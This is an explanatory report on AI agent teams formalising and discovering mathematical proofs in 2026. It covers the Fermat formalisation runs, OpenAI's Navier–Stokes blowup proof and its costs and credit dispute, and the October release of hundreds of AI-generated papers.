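Even so, success still tends to fall as tasks get longer, as in the *Beyond pass@1* tests, and adding agents does not always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 configurations with equal budgets on four sets of tasks. Extra agents helped when a task could be split, but they could make results much worse when each step depended on the last and required many tools. The paper's formula for predicting performance explained only about half of the variation. A formal proof with a known outline is close to the best case for a team of agents.

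### The second run, with 1,000 agents

In November, Anthropic tested whether agents could produce the proof again without Prove2Me. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents did so in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens. One agent led the other 999. They used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and a standard version-control system to combine their code. No researcher steered them, but the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going.

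| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Reported cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook, by a separate group | 30,000 | 7 days | 130,000 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms, on Prove2Me | 6 | 13 days | 151,000 | $400 in subscriptions |
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | About 2 billion output tokens |

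The second Fermat run had a considerable head start. Its agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas proved in August. They also ran on a newer model. The result shows that agents with these advantages no longer need a specialised platform, but not how much of the saving came from the model, the larger team or the material from the first run.

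The two textbook projects are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues point out that their project used newer models and a different platform, and that a flat subscription price is not the same as the cost of computing. Anthropic did not publish a dollar cost for either Fermat run. If output tokens cost $50 per million, the August run's output would cost $300,000, excluding input tokens. Buzzard, whose project received £1 million over five years, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

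### When nobody can draw the graph in advance

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the literature supplied the main steps and good reason to believe each one was true. When an agent wrote a false statement, the likely cause was a missing condition or a mistranslation, and a correct version existed. With an open problem, a false statement may mean that the whole approach is wrong.

Some systems can build the graph as they work. *LEAP* (2026) describes one that adds to its plan gradually and can keep several ways of proving the same statement. In a test of *MerLean-Prover* (2026), the plan for a theorem about groups of symmetries grew from 6 statements to 32 as the system split hard steps and restored a missing condition without which one lemma was false. That theorem already had a proof, so a workable plan had to exist.

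*Goedel-Architect* (2026) sorts failures into two types. Either the statement is wrong and needs correcting, or the proof is too hard and needs smaller steps. On an open problem, "too hard" might also mean that the proof requires a theory nobody has invented. In that case, a system could keep splitting the statement indefinitely without getting closer to a proof.

Lean's check on a split doesn't solve this, because it confirms only that the smaller statements together imply the original. A system could replace the Riemann hypothesis with an equivalent statement, and Lean would accept the step even though the problem was no easier. Plans that rely on several guesses can also easily fail. If a plan needs ten unproved statements and each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%.

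Formal proof can still help with discovery. Anthropic says Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while working on new results, much as it uses numerical experiments. The same methods can also check new arguments.

The number of finished statements is a poor measure of progress on an open problem. Even in the Fermat run, Ribet's theorem and the last major step of Wiles's argument remained unproved until the same minute as the final theorem. There was good reason to expect proofs of those steps because people had proved them decades earlier. In a graph for an open problem, 9,999 of 10,000 statements could be proved while the remaining one is as hard as the original question.

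## Eighty-eight hours on the Navier–Stokes problem

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow. Two weeks after they finished, OpenAI started a much larger run on problems that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026 it announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours into the run. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of them in 2000, and only one had been solved before.

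### The equations and the four statements

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f* and ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right are the push from high pressure towards low, the friction between neighbouring parcels, and an outside influence such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation says that as much fluid leaves any region as enters it. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (*u*·∇)*u*, which multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space, so that a fast flow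 can make itself faster. Friction works against this by evening out differences in speed.

Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a singularity or blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

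Under the official formulation, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, a proof of any one of four statements wins the prize. Statement A is that smooth flows in infinite space always stay smooth when there is no external force. Statement B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's system proved C, and D followed from it. This did not disprove A or B, which concern fluids with no external force.

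OpenAI's 165-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* considers a fluid initially at rest. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, that makes the fluid's speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

### The tightening vortex

Blowup is easy to arrange if the force can be anything. Someone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and define the force as whatever the equations then require. Normally that force becomes infinite too. The challenge is to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and friction terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

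OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inwards and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis, which makes room for more to come in. As it moves inwards it spins faster, as a skater does when pulling in their arms, although friction carries some of the spin back out. If τ is the time left before the singularity, then the sizes change roughly as follows, where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01:

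| Quantity | Proportional to | Change when τ falls 10,000-fold (*h* = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the core | τ^(1/2) | Falls 100-fold |
| Height of the core | τ^(1/2 − *h*) | Falls about 95-fold |
| Speed | τ^(−1/2 − *h*) | Rises about 105-fold |
| Energy of the core | τ^(1/2 − 3*h*) | Falls about 87-fold |

The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume shrinks quickly enough that the energy goes to zero while the speed goes to infinity.

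This core has to join a calmer flow outside it, and the terms do not balance in the ring where they meet. An external force would have to be infinite to correct the imbalance. The proof instead fills the ring with short-lived ripples, called pulses. A tiny external force starts each pulse. The pulse then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, until friction damps it.

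The pulses' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not. Fluid that a pulse moves outwards spins slightly faster than average, and fluid that it moves inwards spins slightly slower, so both movements carry spin outwards. A second family of pulses carries spin and vertical momentum in a different ratio, so a suitable mixture of the two can supply the missing momentum. The pulses become finer and shorter as the singularity approaches, and further corrections remove the remaining infinite errors.

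### Whether the force matters

Most specialists study the equations without an external force because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says the main problem for the equations remains unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the study of forced blowups, replies that every known fluid is under some external force. But the force in this proof is nothing like gravity, because it has to match the vortex exactly.

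Howlett reports that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that this kind of blowup disappears without the force. The method therefore could not be extended to the unforced problem without a completely new idea. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) points to a related feature of the force, which is that it is smooth but not analytic. Its behaviour near one point therefore does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. This force is nonzero in one region and exactly zero outside it, which is impossible for an analytic force.

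Other mathematicians soon used the theorem. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) takes an ordinary smooth flow, clears a small region, inserts a copy of OpenAI's vortex and adjusts the force to account for the resulting errors. Under some measures of closeness, there is therefore a force that produces blowup arbitrarily near any smooth force. This is not true under stricter measures, so whether such forces count as rare depends on the measure used.

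### How the run unfolded

According to OpenAI, the model had been in training only since 28 August and was already much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest named model at the time. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones and on a few other important problems.

The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others received C and D, so the system searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

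OpenAI also set some problems it considered easier. One was whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction, can blow up without an external force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. The unexpected result persuaded staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the larger problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to read. When training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to that version.

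The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts that passed these on to the others. The group that succeeded had received such prompts before it reached its proof on Saturday 5 September.

If the Euler agents started at the beginning, they took up 50 of the 88 hours, leaving at most 38 for the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes. Some groups had been working on Navier–Stokes from the start, so the final proof may still contain ideas from the first two days. The transcripts of Claude's work on the zeta function are detailed enough to trace such ideas, but OpenAI has not published a comparable record.

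GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that each step is correct in the 165-page written proof, which mathematicians would read to learn the method.

### Tokens, messages and dollars

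The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. That would fill a million-token context window 13 times. This mean is rough because 10,000 was the full size of one group, other groups also worked on the problem, and agents joined at different times. A single chain of reasoning running continuously at 70 tokens a second would produce 22 million tokens in 88 hours.

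The agents also sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, or roughly 270 per agent. They averaged one message for every 48,000 tokens of output, so they did a great deal of work between messages. The count does not measure how useful the messages were, and OpenAI did not report a trial in which the same number of agents worked without communicating.

The Euler run was far smaller. A hundred agents each writing 70 tokens a second for 50 hours would produce about 1.3 billion tokens, around 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. OpenAI did not publish the actual token count, and its new model may write at a different speed. The agents in the smaller run still answered a famous question, and did so without using an external force.

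OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems. Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits the company's estimates. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

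These costs are estimates, because the model had no public price and OpenAI's prices for customers differ from what it pays to run its own computers. The calculations also leave out the text that agents read, which could be substantial when thousands of them share their findings.

Reports of the run give different totals mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
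| 50 hours | The Euler proof |
| 88 hours | First launch to Navier–Stokes proof, including the time spent on Euler |
| 105 hours | The same, plus the Lean version |
| 130 billion tokens, 2.7 million messages | All work on Navier–Stokes |
| 300 billion tokens, 4.9 million messages | All the problems attempted |
| "Several million" dollars | Bubeck's estimate of the computing cost |
| $15 million | All 300 billion output tokens at Astra's public price |

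Some reports also mixed up the dates. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the 10,000 agents started, but that is when the model's training began. Quanta Magazine describes the 88 hours as if they came after the Euler proof, which would make the whole effort more than two days longer.

### The decisions people made

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff contributed a step of the proof, but they chose the problems and decided which version each group of agents would attempt. They added Euler as an easier target, judged that its solution made Navier–Stokes promising, and moved most of the computing power to Navier–Stokes. They also gave the agents the Euler proof and arranged for groups to share ideas.

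Some of these decisions needed mathematical judgement. Choosing Euler was sensible but not original. In June, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University had called it the "natural path" to Navier–Stokes in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*. The choice was also far from certain to work. A proof from February had shown that practically any Euler blowup with perfect symmetry around an axis would vanish once friction was restored. OpenAI's main vortex has that symmetry, but its pulses vary around the ring.

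The run was therefore partly autonomous and partly guided. The prompts that passed on ideas drew on the agents' own results, and a program could probably have written them on a schedule. The decision to move all the agents to Navier–Stokes is harder to automate, because someone had to compare the prospects of several unsolved problems based on one success. If the staff had left the agents evenly divided among the problems, those working on Navier–Stokes would have had much less computing power and perhaps no Euler proof to learn from.

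### What Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done

For years, most researchers looking for a blowup used computers to search for a promising flow, then tried to prove that a true solution lay close to it. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took another approach in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised. According to Quanta Magazine, the two built a flow in an infinite series of layers. By 2023 they had used an external force to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but the force was not smooth.

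Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the general method. Write the equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *N*(*u*) stands for everything the flow does by itself. Suppose a smooth flow *u*₁ already solves it with the force *f*₁. Now add a much finer ripple *u*₂, chosen so that

*N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − *N*(*u*₁) ≈ 0.

The ripple can be large while the extra force it needs is very small. Repeating this with finer and finer ripples, each appearing closer to the final moment, can make the flow infinite while the total force stays finite. But a sum of infinitely many smooth forces is not always smooth, and in the earlier results the total force was not fully smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, working with Fan Zheng, also extended the method to a form of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, again with a force that was not fully smooth.

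In late 2025, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who also worked on the elliptic curve records, began trying to close this gap with help from Anthropic and OpenAI models. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote that night that it now looked "very feasible" to settle Navier–Stokes in the near future.

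This makes OpenAI's success less surprising than the problem's reputation suggests. But Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was not public while the agents were working. If none of it reached the agents, they had to get from a rough force to a smooth one and deal with full friction themselves.

Accounts differ on how much the agents' proof relies on the earlier method. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman calls the two the heroes of the story. OpenAI's paper lists 16 references, none by either man. But the list doesn't settle the question, because the model could have learned the method during training or read about it in the stored copy of the internet.

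The proofs share an important idea, letting a large flow amplify ever finer ripples while a smooth external force keeps the equations balanced, but they use the ripples differently. Tao (2026) notes that in the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method, the fine ripples barely affect the larger flow and eventually take over from it. In the proof by OpenAI's agents, the vortex itself becomes infinitely fast, and the ripples are included for their effect on it. That proof is more than a routine extension of the earlier papers, but the decision to use an external force is the part most closely associated with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

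### Whether the run was independent

In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI chose to concentrate on the forced version of the problem after hearing about the pair's work. He also asked whether the model could have been trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the run and that the rumour later turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that it offered to show the pair all its prompts. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denies using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the model. OpenAI says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products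 helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely.

The Euler result is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. The pair had proved blowup with a force, while OpenAI's agents proved the stronger theorem, blowup without a force, which copying would not easily explain. According to Bubeck, the agents' Euler proof used totally different methods. That may be an overstatement. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes the unforced Euler proof as adding localised oscillations and corrections to earlier solutions, which is at least broadly similar to building a flow in layers.

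OpenAI's account also includes an innocent explanation for the forced version. Statements C and D are in the official formulation, and the staff say they assigned all four statements. To check whether the emphasis changed after information arrived from outside, outsiders would need the dated prompts and a record of how many agents worked on each statement. The prompts would not resolve the question about training data.

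The rumour was useful even without any leak of methods. Hearing that someone has succeeded with current AI models is a reason to think that the success rate per attempt is well above zero, and so to spend millions of dollars trying. Willison compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a flaw can be enough for people with AI agents to find it. The rumour was wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved a Millennium problem, but it led OpenAI to start the run when it did. The result is therefore good evidence of what the agents could prove once they had the problem, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have spent so much on it unprompted.

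### A blowup without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. Silvestre had called this question the main problem, and the answer contradicts statement A. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. This older strategy of computer search followed by proof does not depend on a specially designed force.

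Their proof also has a Lean version. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper is 79 pages long and came out before the numerical calculation it relies on. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also published a readable proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations, the question OpenAI's smaller group had settled in September.

The authors used AI heavily in both proofs, but they had studied these equations with AI help for about a year, and nobody has published the number of tokens used. The stronger Navier–Stokes theorem came from mathematicians working with models over a long period, and the weaker one from a few days of intensive computing. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had newer models by November and could read OpenAI's proof, so the two results are not a clean comparison of these ways of working.

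### The other Millennium problems

OpenAI has not said how far its agents got on the other Millennium problems before it moved them to Navier–Stokes. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, but that figure includes the Euler proof and several questions outside the Millennium list. The lack of further solutions in September is weak evidence about what the model could do, because OpenAI cut those attempts short. The same internal model produced hundreds of other results by October, using about three hours of computing for each.

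| Problem | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Proved by Grigori Perelman in 2002–2003 |
| Navier–Stokes | Statements C and D proved in September, unforced blowup in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved in November |
| P versus NP | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
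| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | The mass gap half open |

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. The proof came from an internal AI model and covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Tao describes the proof as enormous and written only in Lean, so mathematicians first tried to work out its strategy.

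## Hundreds of open problems at about three hours of computing each

The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof also worked on a list of about 4,000 other open problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. These results are the best evidence that many open problems don't need days of work or thousands of agents.

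The problems were not all minor. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 90 of them from a list of 500 that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, single objects that refute a general claim. Most of the others are general proofs, which a scored search like AlphaEvolve's is not designed to find.

### What three hours of ChatGPT Pro measures

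ChatGPT Pro is a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot that can use extra computing power on hard questions. "Three hours" of it refers here to an amount of computing, which the internal model may have used in more or less than three hours. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber could not necessarily have found the same proofs in three hours, because the internal model was more capable than the public ones.

Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. They call the token range very rough and the dollar range even rougher. One chain writing 70 tokens a second would produce about 750,000 tokens in three hours, so reaching their range in that time would require a faster model or several chains at once. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1 to 20 million tokens would cost $50 to $1,000, close to their estimate.

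Even 20 million tokens is only 1/6,500 of what the 10,000-agent run used on Navier–Stokes. But a run that small could still last more than three days if it wrote all 20 million tokens in a single unbroken chain at 70 tokens a second. The average also doesn't show how much computing time varied between problems. One result that used 300 hours of Pro computing would add almost an hour to the average of all 372.

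### A success rate of 9%

OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

The three-hour average covers only successes. If every problem on the list used that much computing, the whole effort would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Each result would still be cheap compared with the millions spent on Navier–Stokes. The true total could be higher, because agents that don't find a proof may use their whole budget instead of stopping early.

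OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Leech and colleagues contrast it with the new rate but do not explain what it measured, so the two figures cannot be compared, and the drop is not evidence that the model became worse. A shorter or more carefully chosen list could easily explain the higher earlier rate. The same 372 results would be 45% of a list of about 830 problems.

We also can't infer from the 9% figure how much a larger budget would have helped. Suppose the model made one attempt at each problem. If every problem had a 9% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 61% of the list. But if the model was certain to solve 9% of the problems and unable to solve the rest, ten attempts would still solve 9%. The true result would presumably fall between these two, since open problems vary greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could measure it by giving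 the same model ten or a hundred times the budget on a random sample of the problems it failed to solve.

### Lean certificates, withdrawals and repairs

About 42% of the papers had Lean certificates in the first days after the release. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives the figures as 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts. The percentage is of papers, so a problem with several papers may have a certificate for only some of them. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

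The total was 719 because OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two failed because they used a construction from that paper. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

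The three withdrawals out of 722 papers, a very low rate, reflect only the errors found within a few days. Readers had not yet worked through most of the papers, and more than half had no certificate. Some papers in the October release also rely on others, which adds to the risk because an error in one unformalised paper can invalidate others that look sound. In the Fermat project, agents could build on each other's theorems knowing that Lean had checked them.

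Even the formalised results needed some human checking. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### A strip with no zeros

The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function. The zeros relevant to the Riemann hypothesis all have real parts between 0 and 1. Claude's theorem in August concerned the share of these zeros with real part exactly 1/2 and did not limit how far from 1/2 the others could be. Mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions where the real part is close to 0 or 1, and these regions narrowed farther from the real axis.

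OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, at any height. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. This rules out a quarter of the region where zeros could have been. The theorem also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on.

Limiting where the zeros can lie also limits how irregular the primes can be. Under the new theorem, the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a standard prediction by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with *x*^(1/2) under the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 10^38 primes up to 10^40. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the theorem limits the error in predicting that number to about 10^35, while the hypothesis would limit it to about 10^20.

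Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that a person who had proved this result would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The paper containing the proof introduces a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended theorem.

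However, OpenAI says this theorem did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. If so, the most celebrated result in the release does not show what a short run can do. The 7/8 limit has since been replaced with 1/2 by the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which built on an October result.

### Equations with solutions in fractions

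Another paper deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, from a list that David Hilbert presented in 1900. Hilbert asked for a method that always correctly determines whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has one, since *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 makes both sides 25. A computer could find this solution by trying one pair of numbers after another, but for an equation with no solution, the search would never end.

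Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions remained open. Mathematicians could extend the negative answer to fractions by finding equations that pick out the whole numbers from among them. A method that worked for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody had found suitable equations, and OpenAI's 62-page proof does not need them.

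The proof needs two other new results from the same release, on elliptic curves and related subjects. Neither had outside confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote their review, so a specialist who checks only the 62 pages cannot be sure the theorem is true.

### First Proof, February 2026

Eight months earlier, models had struggled with easier tests. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians set ten research-level questions in various fields and gave entrants a week to answer them with AI. The organisers chose questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The organisers already knew the answers, so the questions were not strictly open problems, although at least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them.

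The organisers first tried public models. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two survived expert review.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's entry, produced by an internal model still in training. The model was meant to think continuously for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. It had initially believed that its attempt at the second problem was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis.

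People gave this model more help than seems to have gone into the October results. They sometimes told it to retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled test, and its account doesn't include thinking times or costs.

The timing of the solutions suggests that training contributed. The model solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as its training continued, including one only two days after another. Some of the gain could have come from extra attempts, since the team kept retrying the problems with newer versions, but James R. Lee of OpenAI credited the training.

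### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

The unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May, was a genuinely open problem. It held that a square grid is close to the best way to place *n* points so that many pairs are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 25 can be written as a sum of two squares in more than one way:

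- 3² + 4² gives eight positions, such as three steps right and four up.
- 5² + 0² gives four positions, each five steps straight along a row or column.

Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns every distance of 5 into a distance of 1, so each point far enough from the edge now has 12 partners at distance 1 instead of four. Larger grids contain distances that give each point even more partners, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that the same limit applies to every other arrangement.

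The model found arrangements that, for some fixed number δ above zero, contain at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large *n*. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a highly symmetric lattice in more than two dimensions and mapped it onto the plane. The result looks nothing like a grid and is too complicated to draw, even with few points. *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, from the newsletter breakingmath, points out that Erdős's grid already used number theory, through sums of two squares. The model used a more powerful structure from the same subject.

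OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof. One of them, Will Sawin, then improved the arrangement, which the model had not shown to be the best possible.

### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's claim that nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. The results covered fields such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and the mathematics behind some forms of encryption, according to *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026). People prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each proof.

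Reports of the cost differ by a factor of ten. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each, but Willison read it as just under $2,000 per problem. Both amounts are small, but neither includes failures, and Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

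eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that a public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours. It had a generic prompt and no internet access. This suggests that the necessary ability was not unique to OpenAI's model. But Claude was working on ten problems that another model had just solved, and nobody should expect it to solve half of an ordinary list of open problems.

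| Date in 2026 | Problems tried | Results | Computing or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (First Proof) | 10, with answers known to the organisers | At least 5 probably correct | No figure |
| May (unit distance) | 1 announced | Conjecture disproved | "Dirt cheap", according to Brown |
| August | 10 announced, failures undisclosed | 10, all with Lean certificates | About $2,000, apparently for all ten |
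| October | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them full solutions | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |

The table does not show a steady rise in thinking time. Better models are the most likely reason for most of the progress, although OpenAI did not run the February model on the October problems for comparison. The October results also differ from the earlier ones because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it tried. Without that number, readers could not tell whether the 372 successes came from 500 problems or 50,000.

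### Mathematicians' requests and OpenAI's replies

The release followed months of argument about how laboratories should publish AI-generated mathematics. More than two dozen Fields medallists had warned in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members are unpaid and can say anything in public except confidential information.

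The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before OpenAI released the papers. OpenAI followed some of the recommendations.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Summarised the reasoning for ten results and estimated the computing used |
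| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 problems tried |
| Formal proofs where possible | Published Lean certificates for about 42% of the papers and promised more |
| Readable papers that credit earlier ideas | Promised better writing and citations in future releases |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, while looking for alternatives |
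| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| An end to testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Declined |

At most ten results came with their prompts, which makes it harder to judge how independently the model worked. A prompt could contain just the statement of a problem, or it could also name a promising method. A good hint can help a great deal, as when AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets after researchers told it how good a set was possible. OpenAI's description of one agent and one prompt rules out continual human help during most of the runs, but people could still have supplied mathematical direction at the start.

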